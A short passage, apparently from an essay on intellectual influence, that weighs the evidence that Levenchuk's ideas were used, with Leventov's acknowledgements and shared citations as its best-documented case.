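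There is little evidence that people used the ideas, apart from one good case. Several hundred students a week were following the curriculum in 2023, which shows exposure more than use. The page for the stack talk has two comments, both from the same person and both just the Russian word for "great". Levenchuk says working projects already use the First Principles Framework, but that is his own system.

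Leventov is the best-documented case of someone getting ideas through Levenchuk. In his acknowledgements he "especially" thanks Levenchuk for discussions and for pointing him to much of the work he cites. Leventov also credits other particular debts, such as to the two people who led him to the physicist James Crutchfield, so his thanks to Levenchuk are more than politeness. The texts support this too, since both men cite Vanchurin's theory of evolution and the Pong experiment, and both use the unusual word "memome". Leventov's article came out months before Levenchuk's paper, so he must have got the ideas from earlier writings, from conversation or from his own reading. He doesn't mention the blog. His readers were English speakers, so in this case the ideas went from English to Levenchuk and then back into English.
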